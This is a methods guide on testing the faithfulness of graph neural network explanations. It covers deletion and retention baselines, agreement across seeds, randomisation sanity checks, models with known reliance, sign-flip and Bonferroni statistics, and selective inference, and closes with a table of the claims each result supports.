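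For 50 random forecasts and 50 of the least accurate ones, removing inputs in the explainer's order changed the output more than either alternative did. This is good evidence for that model, though the model predicts quantities rather than labels. Lucatelli and colleagues never removed the target's most recent value, because the network copies it directly to the output and any ranking that put it first would have looked faithful.

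Feature magnitude can't serve as a reference for the nitrobenzene graph, because every atom has a single 1 among its features and so all atoms tie. Ranking atoms by their number of bonds would be better. For edges, He and colleagues used random scores and a simple rule based on the sign of the gradient as references. If an elaborate explainer does no better than such a rule, one can use the rule instead.

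### Repeat the test on retrained models

Everything so far concerns one trained model. A claim about the data, or about what classifiers of this kind rely on, has to hold across models trained with different random seeds.

Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, trained 116 graph networks to predict a car's next action in a traffic scene and kept the 32 that performed within 5% of the best. They compared how these 32 models ranked 45 features. Agreement on the full ranking, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for 32 random rankings would be about 0.03.

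Agreement on the few most important features looked better, with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect. But this kappa, as described, sets chance agreement at one half. Random rankings would therefore score about 0.91 for the top feature and 0.60 for the top five, because any two short lists leave out mostly the same features. So the overlap between top-K lists also needs to be compared with the overlap between random ones.

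The study ranked features rather than nodes, and lists of nodes can be much more stable. *Learning Multi-Scale Hypergraph for High-Order Brain Connectivity Analysis* (2026) reports Jaccard overlaps above 0.80 and 0.73 between the top-20 brain regions from different seeds, or about 18 and 17 shared regions. The paper presents this stability as support for the biological reliability of its findings, but lists can also be stable when the classifier relies on a shortcut.

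If the lists differ between seeds, the tester has to limit the claim to the model tested. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) finds no simple relationship between how much models' predictions differ and how much the reasons for those predictions differ. It recommends controlling the sources of randomness in training so that others can reproduce the predictions and explanations.

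### Check the test itself

A basic check is to replace the model's weights with random ones and run the explainer again. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes this check and a slower one, which retrains the model on shuffled labels. The explanation should change substantially in both checks. An explainer that always lists atoms alphabetically would fail because its output doesn't depend on the model.

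*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the new explanation need not be empty, because even an untrained network can pick up some information. To judge how different it should be, Lucatelli and colleagues compared the trained model's explanations with those of five randomised models, and the randomised models' explanations with one another. In their hurricane example, the trained model's explanations were always less similar to the randomised models' explanations than the latter were to one another. Top-K lists can also be compared with chance, since two random top-10 lists from 90 regions share about one region on average. If nine of the ten regions remain after randomisation, the list reflects something other than training, perhaps which regions have the most edges.

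Passing this check is weak evidence, since an explainer that returned random nodes would also pass. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that noise in an explanation improves its result on such checks. It also shows that randomising only the last layers leaves some of the network's activity nearly unchanged, so a good explanation may rightly change little.

A stronger check uses a model for which we already know which parts of the input it relies on. Training a model on a planted pattern doesn't guarantee this, because the model may use only part of the pattern. Himmelhuber et al. (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found that just the square or the triangle of a planted house-shaped pattern was enough for the correct prediction in nearly all cases. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained an image model that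 reached 100% accuracy while ignoring half of the intended evidence.

Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network counts the pixels of certain colours, so they know exactly which pixels it uses. They also gave it a second mode in which any unfamiliar colour causes erratic output, to imitate a trained model on strange inputs. Ordinary tests that alter the input were unreliable in this mode. An explainer that fails on such a network may well fail elsewhere, but passing doesn't guarantee that it works on other models.

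Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) did this with trained models in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. They assigned labels at random, so that nothing in the original images predicted them, and then altered part of every image that had one particular label. A model can achieve high accuracy only by using the altered part. Of the five explainers they tested on such models, the best gave the altered part 69% of the total importance on average, when it should have given nearly all.

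For molecules, one could assign labels by coin toss, then attach an iodine atom to molecules with one label and a bromine atom to the others. A model that guessed would reach at least 70% accuracy on 50 test molecules only 0.3% of the time, so even 70% would be good evidence that a model uses the added atom. If a test rates other atoms as more important than the added atom for both labels, we shouldn't trust its results on real molecules.

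### Count independent results

Explanations of 50 graphs from one model all depend on what that model happened to learn, so they are not 50 independent results about models of that kind. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore average over graphs first, so that each of their ten seeds contributes one number, and then use a sign-flip test. If there were no effect, each number would be as likely to be positive as negative, so they try all 1,024 combinations of signs and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

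With ten seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With five seeds it is 2/32, or about 0.06, which misses the usual 5% level even if all five models agree. With six it is 2/64, or about 0.03, so six seeds are enough to reach that level if all the models agree.

If the claim concerns one deployed classifier, the graph is the right unit of analysis, and testing more graphs helps. More graphs can also help when the claim is broader. In *Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes* (2026), a study of 24 protein networks, results varied about three times as much between networks as between training runs on the same network, so more runs would hardly have made the estimates more precise.

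Testing many nodes also produces false positives. If none of 90 brain regions matters, testing each at the 5% level will still flag four or five on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/90, or about 0.0006. A p-value that small requires at least 1,799 random reference sets per region. A region that misses the threshold may still have an effect. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* accordingly interprets its null result as no detectable effect at that sample size.

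### Choosing and testing on the same data

Suppose 90 regions have values that are pure noise, and we pick the ten highest. Those ten will average about 1.7 standard deviations above the true mean. An ordinary test would find a very large difference between them and the other 80, but only because we picked them for being high.

A study of many people can avoid this by testing on new data, but a single graph has no second copy. Nishino and colleagues instead correct the test for the selection, an approach called selective inference. Their method takes the CAM scores of a graph, scaled from 0 to 1, and calls nodes above 0.7 salient and nodes up to 0.3 non-salient. The null hypothesis is that the two groups have the same true mean:

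$$H_0:\; \frac{1}{|V^+|}\sum_{v \in V^+}\sum_i \mu_{v,i} \;=\; \frac{1}{|V^-|}\sum_{v \in V^-}\sum_i \mu_{v,i}$$

Here $V^+$ and $V^-$ are the salient and non-salient nodes, and $\mu_{v,i}$ is the value of feature $i$ at node $v$ without noise.

The method compares the observed difference only with differences that would have led to the same selection. It finds these by varying the difference between the groups, holding the rest of the data fixed, and recording which values still lead the classifier to highlight the same nodes. Suppose the observed difference is 2.5 standard errors, and the selection stays the same only above 2.2. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.01. But if the groups do not really differ, about 45% of the differences above 2.2 also exceed 2.5, so the corrected p-value is 0.45.

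Nishino and colleagues checked this on 1,000 artificial graphs per setting, with 32 to 256 nodes and no real differences. The corrected test had a false positive rate of about 5%, as intended, while the ordinary test's rate was higher. A Bonferroni correction for every possible selection gave almost no false positives but was much worse at finding real differences. In recordings of brain activity without the expected response to an image, the ordinary test gave misleadingly small p-values, while the corrected test gave large ones.

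The method assumes normally distributed noise, although the error rate stayed close to 5% under several other distributions. It also requires a network whose scores are piecewise linear, which rules out some designs, such as graph transformers.

The more important limit is that the hypothesis concerns the data, not the classifier. The guarantee holds however the network was trained, so even a network with random weights could highlight a real voltage shift and produce a significant result. Conversely, a classifier can rely on nodes whose average features are the same as those of the rest. In the nitrobenzene graph, every atom's features add up to 1, so the two means are equal whichever atoms the model uses. A significant result means that the highlighted nodes differ from the others, but showing that the model relies on them requires changing the input and observing the output.

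Deletion and retention tests are also less informative when the explainer has optimised for them. GNNExplainer searches for edges that preserve the prediction, so beating random sets on retention mostly shows that the search worked. A test that the explainer didn't optimise for, such as EST, provides more independent evidence.

### What each result allows one to say

| Result | What one may say |
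|---|---|
| The set preserves the label, beats matched sets on both tests and passes EST | Under the changes tested, these nodes are enough for this prediction, and removing them matters more than removing comparable nodes. |
| It passes retention and EST, but deleting it changes little | These nodes are enough, but others can replace them. |
| Deleting it changes the label, but keeping it doesn't preserve the label | The prediction depends on these nodes together with others not shown. |
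| It passes retention but fails EST | The set may encode the label without showing the reasons for it. |
| It does no better than matched sets on either test | There is no evidence that this list is better than a random one. The model may still use these nodes. |
| It passes with only one kind of removal or one value of K | The claim holds only for that removal or that K. |
| It passes for one model, but other seeds give different lists | The claim holds for this model, not for the data or for similar models. |
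| The list barely changes when all the weights are random | The list is not evidence of what the model learned. |
| The test gives wrong answers for a model with known reliance | The test can't settle the claim. |
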